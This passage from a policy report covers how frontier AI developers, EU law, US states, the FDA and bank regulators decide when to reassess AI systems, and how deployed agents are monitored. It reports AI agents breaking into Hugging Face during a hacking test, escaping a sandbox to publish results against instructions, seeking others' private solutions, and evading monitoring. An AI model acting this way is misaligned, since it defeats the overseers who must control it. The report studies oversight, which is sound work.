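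On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The comparable line in the 2023 draft referred to flaws of every severity "across all software projects". That standard would be almost impossible to test, and the narrower wording makes the threshold more likely to take effect while a response is still useful.

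The designation did not stop the release. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling Astra out to selected customers on 3 September, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Such a threshold puts conditions on a release, and the developer decides whether it has met them. In OpenAI's favor, it acted on a possibility, slowed its own research and took 25 days to gather more evidence. But in 2023 it had said that safeguards should be ready by the time a model reached Critical, not just by the time it was released. In mid-August 2026 OpenAI was still moving Astra's workloads into secure environments, days after concluding that the model might already have reached Critical.

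The Hugging Face break-in also came more than three weeks before the August determination, and a different unreleased model carried out most of it. OpenAI's thresholds didn't prevent that model from attacking real systems during a test. One reason may be that a capability threshold doesn't cover whether a model will stay within its instructions.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the rewriting of OpenAI's framework

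In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A capability threshold alone probably wouldn't have stopped the release, since OpenAI had released the earlier Astra with safeguards despite its Critical rating.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced in August it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

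The clearest sign of the new approach is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A planned stage of work would then start a new assessment, and such a stage is easy to recognise and comes before the risk. The requirement would have applied to the training runs in which OpenAI's agents first began leaving each other messages in May. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

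These rules are stronger than a review tied to release, but OpenAI described the September guidelines as initial and was still working on a framework to codify them. That framework will need to define when a run has changed enough to require new documentation. Otherwise, a safety case written in the first week could still be applied to a model that has become much more capable by the eighth week.

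### When a developer promises to stop

A trigger is of limited use if the developer can continue whatever the result. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Since version 3.0, that commitment has depended partly on competitors.

Anthropic promises to delay if it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies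 if some competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards. This is arguably the most dangerous situation, and a fairly likely one. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in cases like this.

Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone lets careless ones take the lead, which could leave the world less safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite adds that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside review, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but leaves open whether the change will do good overall. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

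A promise that Anthropic expected to break would have given false assurance, but the weaker promise makes it harder to predict what the company will do after a bad test result. OpenAI has left itself similar room. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. A competitor's release can therefore lead to a looser policy as well as a new assessment.

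### How outside reviewers score the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison. In December 2025, the researchers, from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new science.

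Several of the weaknesses affect triggers directly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" that a tester cannot measure. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification.

The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The benchmark comes largely from an earlier framework by some of the same researchers, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with SaferAI about what a policy should contain. The assessment also predates Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's rewrite. Anthropic's Risk Reports might raise its transparency score, while its weaker promise to pause could lower its overall score.

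Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their policies focus on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a danger outside those categories won't cross any of their thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 draft did include a continual search for "unknown unknowns" and a process for adding new categories. A company could give that search its own deadline, for example by requiring two weeks of open-ended testing by outside experts before each new model goes into use.

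## Reassessment after changes in law and regulated industries

Changing a law usually takes years, while an AI developer can rewrite its own safety policy at any time, so legislators need a trigger for reassessment that will still make sense for products they have never seen. They must decide how large a change to a product has to be to require a new assessment, who judges whether a particular change is that large, and who carries out the assessment.

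The AI company, the vendor and the payroll company can each change the payroll agent. A law that made only the payroll company responsible for reassessing the agent would put that duty on the company that knows least about what the other two change.

### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices and other regulated products (Annex I) and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and education (Annex III). Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

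The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using it. The EU AI Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example, which is similar to the significant changes NIST lists for federal computers. Changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

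Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tests the definition on a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs:

| Change | How the definition applies |
|---|---|
| HR also uses the tool to judge staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis | Probably substantial, unless the first assessment anticipated it |
| HR uses it for every advertised job | Unclear, since it affects more people but has no new data or functions |
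| HR retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear, since accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, since the vendor offers these settings but they can alter the risk |
| The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside | Depends largely on what the first assessment allowed for |

The last row describes the change that the payroll company would face most often. As Schnurr points out, providers can choose how broadly to set the scope of the first assessment, and this determines how much reassessment anyone has to do later. A vendor might write that it will adopt each new version of its supplier's model as long as accuracy on 1,000 test applications doesn't fall. It could then replace the model three times in five months and argue that it had planned every change. That argument seems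 weak, because nobody can assess the effects of a model that doesn't exist yet, but the Act's wording doesn't settle the point.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body for most Annex III uses, including hiring. The company that would pay for a new assessment is therefore usually the first to decide whether it needs one, although a regulator can disagree later.

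Responsibility can also move to a customer. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system or uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. Correcting payslips is probably not a high-risk purpose, so the payroll agent would not have needed a conformity assessment. If HR then set up the agent to rank employees for promotion, the payroll company could become the provider of a high-risk system without any change to the model.

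Less deliberate uses are harder to classify. Schnurr describes HR staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates, but still rank the candidates themselves. If this triggered the rule, a very large number of ordinary employers would become providers. An agent might also drift into a high-risk task that no person chose for it, and the Act doesn't clearly assign responsibility when this happens. Apple and Microsoft, which would both benefit from a narrow reading, were among the supporters of the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared, but the ambiguities he describes are in the text of the law.

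### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. They were originally due to apply to the hiring tool, and to any high-risk uses of the payroll agent, on 2 August 2026. The amendments took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

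Systems already on the market get further relief. If a vendor sells the first copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment. The duties begin only when the vendor significantly changes the design. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

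This spares companies from recertifying old products that work well. It also gives the vendor a reason to avoid improvements, or to describe them as minor, because the first significant change triggers all the duties. The payroll company could end up with an older, less accurate tool.

Providers of high-risk systems will also have to run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life. This should help them notice when a series of small updates has added up to a substantial change. The Omnibus dropped a planned compulsory template and requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would then have three months to use it before their duties begin.

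### One third of the original computation

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models such as Model M have applied since August 2025. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, somebody who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a proxy for such a change, which is a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training computation.

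Suppose the AI company trained Model M on 10 trillion tokens, and the payroll company fine-tunes it on 2,000 corrections of about 1,000 tokens each. If every token takes the same amount of computation, the fine-tuning uses one five-millionth of the original total. The payroll company would need about 1.7 million times as much data to reach the threshold. Yet in the 2023 experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid most of a model's safety training.

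The threshold is therefore nearly useless for detecting danger. It works better for deciding who has to do paperwork, since a much lower threshold could give thousands of hobbyists a day the duties of an AI company. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a modifier who crosses the threshold normally has to document only the modification, but takes on every systemic-risk duty if the model is classed as having systemic risk.

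Many modifiers don't know how much computation went into training the original model. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the fallback threshold for those who can't estimate it, which is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. If a developer trained a systemic-risk model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a modifier who knew this could use about 1.7 × 10²⁶ more before becoming a provider. A modifier who didn't know would have a limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is 50 times lower. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure, which developers have no obvious reason to disclose.

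The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the developer does to a model after the main training run, before or after release, is part of that model's lifecycle. This sensibly stops a company from escaping its duties by renaming a model. But it also means that a developer could greatly improve Model M through reinforcement learning without creating a "new model" that would prompt a fresh assessment.

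Measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed would come closer to the underlying test. A report from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, discusses comparing two versions' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. The second method can find changes that an overall score hides. If an update corrects 60 of 1,000 answers and makes 60 correct ones wrong, the score stays the same although 12% of the results have changed. Someone would still have to decide whether a 12% change is large.

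### Triggers in the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, has more useful triggers for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. They agree to run light evaluations at trigger points they define in advance, based for example on elapsed time, training computation, stage of development, computation per answer, or the tools a model can use.

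Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. Further training, new tools, a serious incident, or evidence that the original tests were poor could each do so. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before customers get the new version. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

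These rules cover better scaffolds and larger token budgets as well as further training. But the developer chooses the trigger points and judges whether its earlier argument still holds, as it does under the companies' own policies. The AI Office receives the full report, so the payroll company may never learn that Model M's developer has revised the report.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The legislature didn't define that phrase, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to explain in a public document how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company could choose a very lenient definition, but because the definition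 is public, outsiders can at least hold the company to it.

These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This requirement is the part of the law most relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. The requirement might not have helped much, because a summary written at the end of June 2026 could have reported only what OpenAI's leaders understood then.

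New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit couldn't assess each new model in time, but the auditor could check whether a company followed its own triggers for reassessment. This check requires dated records rather than difficult capability tests.

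Federal law could override all three. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so it would take Congress or a court to remove these duties.

### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Normally, the manufacturer has to send the FDA a new marketing submission for each significant change. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the manufacturer can then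 make each covered change without a new application.

The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the modifications, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their expected impact.

One of Schnurr's examples is an AI system that estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery. If an American manufacturer sold it, a plan might contain the following, with invented figures:

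- **Modifications.** Once a year the manufacturer retrains the system on newer records from more hospitals. The inputs, the type of patient and the purpose of the score stay the same.
- **Protocol.** Staff keep aside the records of 500 patients who had complications and never train on them. The new version has to flag at least as many of these patients as the old one, without more false alarms, and its detection rate can't fall by more than 3 percentage points in any age group.
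- **Impact assessment.** Newer records may come mostly from older patients, so accuracy could improve for them and decline for the young. The manufacturer explains how the age-group rule protects younger patients.

Suppose the old version flags 450 of the 500 patients and the new one flags 465. Among the 100 patients under 50, however, the old version flags 90 and the new one flags 84. That 6-point fall exceeds the 3-point limit, so the manufacturer can't release the new version under the plan. It can try again with more records from young patients, or keep the old version in use. To relax the limit, it generally has to go back to the FDA.

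A fall of that size among only 100 patients could be due to chance, so a good plan would also require larger groups. The FDA can ask for them during its review, before anyone has results. This timing may be the method's greatest strength, because a manufacturer that sets its pass mark after seeing the scores will be tempted to choose one that the new version meets.

The method has a weakness when several systems work together. In Schnurr's hospital, a second system monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. It uses the first system's surgical risk score to set its thresholds, with looser ones for low-risk patients. If an update to the first system passes all its tests but moves 40 of every 1,000 patients from high to low risk, the ward system will raise an alarm later for those 40, although its maker tested it only with the old scores. Schnurr thinks the update,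 judged on its own, would probably not be a substantial modification under the AI Act either. The hospital is best placed to find the problem, by testing the two systems together after each update.

### Could such a plan cover a general-purpose model?

The surgical system has one purpose, one kind of output and a result that doctors can check after 30 days. Its manufacturer can therefore list the changes it intends to make and test nearly everything that matters about them. A developer of a general-purpose model can list intended changes, such as three more months of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, but not what the model will be able to do afterwards. A regulator that approved a plan for "further training" would be approving every ability the training produced.

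A narrow product built on such a model is a better candidate. The payroll agent's vendor could commit to adopting a new version of Model M only if it answers at least 485 of 500 fresh payslip questions correctly, never reveals a colleague's salary in 1,000 varied attempts, and gets no new permissions. The last condition provides much of the protection, because an agent that can only draft corrections can do only limited harm, even if the new model has unexpected skills.

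For the model itself, the developer's plan could list limits instead of changes. The developer might commit to release updates without a full reassessment as long as the model's time horizon on hacking tasks, measured with a large token budget, stays below four hours and its safeguards remain in place. Any update that broke either condition would need a new assessment. This would save effort on the many updates that change little. But it depends on tests that models soon saturate, and it would not protect against a danger for which nobody had set a limit.

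Medical manufacturers must also get the FDA to accept a plan before using it. General-purpose models need no comparable approval before release in the United States. Without an outside reviewer, a plan would be another company safety policy, with the developer writing it, accepting it and judging its own results.

### Banks and model risk

Banks have used statistical models for decades to set prices, detect fraud and decide who gets a loan. From April 2011, US banks managed the risk of errors in these models under SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance combined most elements of cybersecurity practice. A bank kept an inventory of its models, validated each one before use, reviewed it at least annually, and validated it again after a material change.

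In validation, people with enough independence and expertise examine a model's assumptions, data and results. The yearly review could be much lighter than validation, since its purpose was to decide whether the existing validation was still good enough. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

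Suppose a model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 450 do. The bank knows that something is wrong with the model or its assumptions about the economy, and can recalibrate or replace the model. This check works well because a credit model produces a number that can be compared with what later happens. A chatbot that answers any question a customer types produces no single number that can be checked this way.

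The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, in a joint decision with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no yearly minimum for reassessment. Timing depends on a model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and practical constraints. Validation should generally come before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely.

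The agencies also say that a bank can simply keep a model that matters little today on its list and monitor the conditions under which it might become important. This form of event-driven reassessment is sensible and takes little effort, and the payroll company could do the same for an assistant that only a few employees use. For vendors' models, the agencies recommend continued monitoring and comparison with real outcomes, even when the vendor won't reveal its code or data.

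The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but still covers other kinds of AI. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this explicit exclusion among the main changes from the 2011 guidance. A bank therefore has detailed federal advice on revalidating an old credit-scoring model after adjusting it, but has to rely on its general risk management when a supplier replaces the language model in its customer chatbot.

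There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, since guidance built around numerical estimates could lead banks to produce elaborate validation files that reveal little about a chatbot. But because these systems change rapidly, they also need clear rules on when to reassess them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* notes that such a request imposes no new rules.

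## Monitoring AI systems after deployment and revising the safety case

Once the agent is in use, the payroll company has to combine evidence from several sources because, unlike a bank with a credit model, it has no single outcome to check the agent against. It can collect some of that evidence every day and some much less often, as in NIST's guidance on continuous monitoring for federal computers.

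In a survey for NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that organisations should monitor AI systems in use, but few standards or proven methods for doing it. NIST published the results in March as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4).

### Six sources of evidence

| Method | Who usually holds the data | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
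| Repeated fixed tests | Whoever runs the tests | A change in performance on known tasks | Anything the questions don't cover |
| Usage analysis | The company that stores the conversations | Uses and requests that testers never thought of | Why somebody asked, and use of other services |
| Action logs | Whoever runs the agent and the systems it touches | What the agent opened, changed or sent | Its reasons, and anything outside the logged systems |
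| Review of the model's reasoning | Mostly the developer | Plans and mistakes, sometimes before they lead to action | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Incident reports | Users, suppliers and public databases | Failures that nobody predicted | Harm that nobody notices or reports |
| Field studies | Researchers and the employer | How people's work changes around the system | Rare events and recent changes |

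The payroll company can run fixed tests by itself, so they are the easiest place to start. It needs a baseline score from the day of its assessment and a rule for how far the score may fall before somebody investigates. The test questions have known answers, but when an employee asks a new question, somebody has to work out the answer by hand to check whether the agent was right. Rao and colleagues note that such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.

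The company may depend on its vendor for usage analysis, since the vendor probably stores the conversations. Even with every conversation, the company couldn't be certain what users intended. Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to find patterns across many conversations, has the same limitation. For example, forty questions about who approves overtime could come from confused new staff or from one person planning a fraud.

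Action logs are better evidence of what an agent did, but they are often scattered. The agent's tool calls may be in the vendor's logs, its payroll changes in the database's logs and its messages in the mail server's logs, so somebody has to match them up.

A model's written reasoning can show what it was trying to do. OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if a monitor can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. Training can make the reasoning less reliable as evidence, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to write it whatever it does. OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. A model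 may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being monitored or tested.

Public incident databases each use their own criteria, and one participant in NIST's workshops said that what they record depends heavily on news coverage. Small harms spread over many people may never be counted as an incident. If the payroll agent underpaid 4,000 employees by 50 cents a month, they would lose a total of $24,000 a year, and perhaps nobody would complain. Pop-up surveys don't help much, since most people ignore them and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

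Field studies could show whether the payroll clerks still check corrections carefully after the agent has been right for two months, but such studies are slow. One workshop participant said that an organisation can take months to approve a study, even one exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 specialists from federal agencies, another was for 26 from universities, industry and civil society, and the largest had 157 participants. Staff also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring, here with examples from the payroll agent:

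- **Functionality:** does it still calculate overtime correctly?
- **Operational:** does it still answer promptly on payday?
- **Human factors:** do clerks understand why it proposes a correction?
- **Security:** can an employee trick it into revealing a colleague's salary?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the law on handling pay records?
- **Large-scale impacts:** do agents like this one, across thousands of employers, make work better or worse for the people they pay?

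New capabilities are hard to place in this scheme. Rao and colleagues include capabilities in their definition of functionality monitoring, but summarize the category as checking whether the system continues to work as intended. That check could miss a new capability, since an agent that has become good at attacking databases can still correct payslips as intended. Participants asked how to watch for unexpected abilities under the security category, but got no settled answer.

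NIST groups two barriers under "pace of change". The first is that human reviewers can't keep up as a system gains users. If a clerk needs two minutes to check a conversation, 200 conversations a day take nearly seven hours, and 2,000 would require about nine full-time clerks. A second model can do some of the checking, but participants were unsure how to combine its judgements with those of human reviewers.

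The second barrier is constant change around the system. Vendors add features to AI tools that a company already uses, and staff have to work out whether they can monitor each feature and whether it fits company policy. With agents, both the agent and its surroundings change. Documentation falls behind. One paper in the review argues that a standard written today probably won't be good enough in a year.

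Participants also wanted to know how often to monitor. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether monitoring should follow a schedule or respond to events, and one suggested that it might do both. A paper in the review raises the questions of what should trigger a re-evaluation and when an organisation can stop, for instance after it withdraws a model. NIST's *New Report*, its summary of the findings, lists how often to monitor as an open question. Federal agencies have long combined scheduled and event-driven reviews for ordinary computers, so the hard part is choosing which events should trigger a review.

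The workshops and literature review ended by mid-2025, about a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The problems with agents have probably grown since mid-2025. Rao and colleagues record what practitioners found difficult, but not how common each difficulty is.

### False alarms and late alarms

As with the tests for a changed model, a stricter nightly test gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

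Suppose the payroll agent answers the same 500 questions every night and gets 480 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4. An update then lowers the average to 476. If the scores follow a bell curve and each night is independent of the others, the company can expect these results:

| Chance of a false alarm each night | False alarms a year | Average wait before the test detects the update |
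|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 4 nights |
| 1% | 3 or 4 | 11 nights |
| 0.1% | 1 every 2.7 years | 55 nights |

A sequential test does better by adding up evidence across nights. The company keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each night it subtracts the agent's number of correct answers from 480, subtracts another 2 to allow for chance, and adds the result to the total. If the total would fall below zero, the company sets it to zero. A score of 477 adds 1, and a score of 483 takes away 5. While the agent stays the same, the total mostly stays low. After the update, the total rises by about 2 a night and reaches an alarm limit of 20 in about 10 nights.

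With this limit, false alarms occur about once every two and a half years, almost as rarely as with the strictest nightly test in the table, which takes 55 nights to detect the same update. A sudden drop to 440 would trigger the sequential test on the first night.

The more measures a company tracks, the more false alarms it gets. With 50 independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm every night, it would get about 180 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. It should reserve alarms for the few measures that would change a decision and review the others once a month.

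Monitors that read an agent's actions can also produce mostly false alerts, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 5 of an agent's 10,000 conversations in a month contain a serious breach. A monitor that catches all five but also flags 1% of the harmless conversations would send staff about 105 alerts, 100 of them false. OpenAI handles this in stages, according to Help Net Security. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look at the whole sequence of events. Likely violations of critical security limits then go to staff.

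### How OpenAI paused and restored a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of monitoring that led to a decision. OpenAI had tested a model designed to work alone for very long periods, then given some of its staff access to it. Staff saw the model misbehave in ways the tests hadn't covered.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, and published the results. Earlier models had given up at the same point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

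In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. OpenAI concluded that a monitor that approves or blocks single actions isn't enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A dishonest employee can similarly work out a colleague's salary from several answers that each seem harmless.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, pauses the session when something looks wrong, and alerts the user. The user can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI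 judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following several weeks.

This is good evidence that limited, monitored use can find problems that tests miss, and that a company will sometimes act on them. The evidence for the new safeguards is weaker, because OpenAI replayed only failures it already knew about, and the model didn't necessarily repeat them. One of the missed actions that OpenAI called low-severity was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, but an outside reviewer might have rated it as more severe.

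The safeguards also covered only one setting. On the day OpenAI published this account, it found evidence connecting its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened during a hacking test.

### Keeping a safety case current

Monitoring is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to an alarm, and some of NIST's participants said it was unclear what to do. A safety case is a structured argument that can connect alarms to responses. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

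A case written once will go out of date like any other assessment. To keep it current, the organisation breaks the argument into claims and links each claim to an indicator, a measurement that should stay within a limit as long as the claim is true. When the indicator passes the limit, the organisation has to reopen the claim. For the payroll agent, with invented figures, part of the case might look like this:

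| Claim | Evidence at launch | Indicator | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's corrections are accurate | 480 of 500 test questions right | Running total from the nightly test | A total of 20 |
| The agent can't change anyone's pay by itself | A check of its permissions | The same check every night | Any permission to submit corrections |
| Clerks catch wrong corrections | 19 of 20 planted errors caught | 20 planted errors a month | Fewer than 17 caught |
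| The agent doesn't reveal colleagues' salaries | No leaks in 1,000 attempts | Log searches and employees' reports | One confirmed leak |
| The supplier is still running the model that the company tested | A sample of the model's answers | Comparison with new answers | A confirmed difference or a notice from the supplier |

Suppose the clerks catch only 14 of the 20 planted errors in May. The company can no longer rely on them to stop the agent's bad corrections, though the agent may be as accurate as ever. A named manager has to decide within a set time whether to retrain the clerks, restrict the agent to simple corrections or switch it off. The manager then records the decision and the new evidence in the safety case.

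Writing down how the claims depend on one another also helps. For example, if IT lets the agent submit corrections itself, the indicator for the second claim fails that night. The third claim also loses its value, even if its own indicator looks fine, because the clerks no longer see every correction before it takes effect.

The method has two weaknesses. First, staff may try to improve the indicator rather than the work it measures, a danger that NIST's participants also raised. Clerks who know that planted errors arrive in the first week of each month will read more carefully that week, so the company should vary the timing. Second, and more seriously, an indicator can reopen only a claim that somebody wrote, and none of the claims in the table concerns new abilities. The company could add one, for example that nobody could use the agent, with its present permissions, to cause serious harm.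 It could then reopen that claim whenever a credible outsider reports a dangerous new use of Model M.

### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation for training runs, a similar approach applied to the developer. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

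*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how a safety case is written and reviewed. The training team writes the case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the training run.

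Two of the rules deal with reassessment. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time limit, the run pauses automatically. If OpenAI discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, it must start its plan for pausing every affected run. The automatic pause may be the best of these ideas, but it wouldn't stop a run if staff responded to the alert and mistakenly judged that all was well. In June, on-call staff who responded to a security alert advised that a hacking test could continue.

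A gradual rise in ability might not count as a new problem under the second rule, so the safety case would also need capability indicators with limits. The guidelines suggest a similar approach for evaluation awareness. The Indian Express reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and should set levels that block further progress. Developers should also store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

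The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use, but in November OpenAI wrote that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. After an agent got round the company's internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "Control Room" system that can stop further model output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction.

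Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks that carrying out all of it would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. That seems fair, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and a pause costs the company money, so much depends on whether outsiders can check the safety cases.

### Evaluators inside the companies

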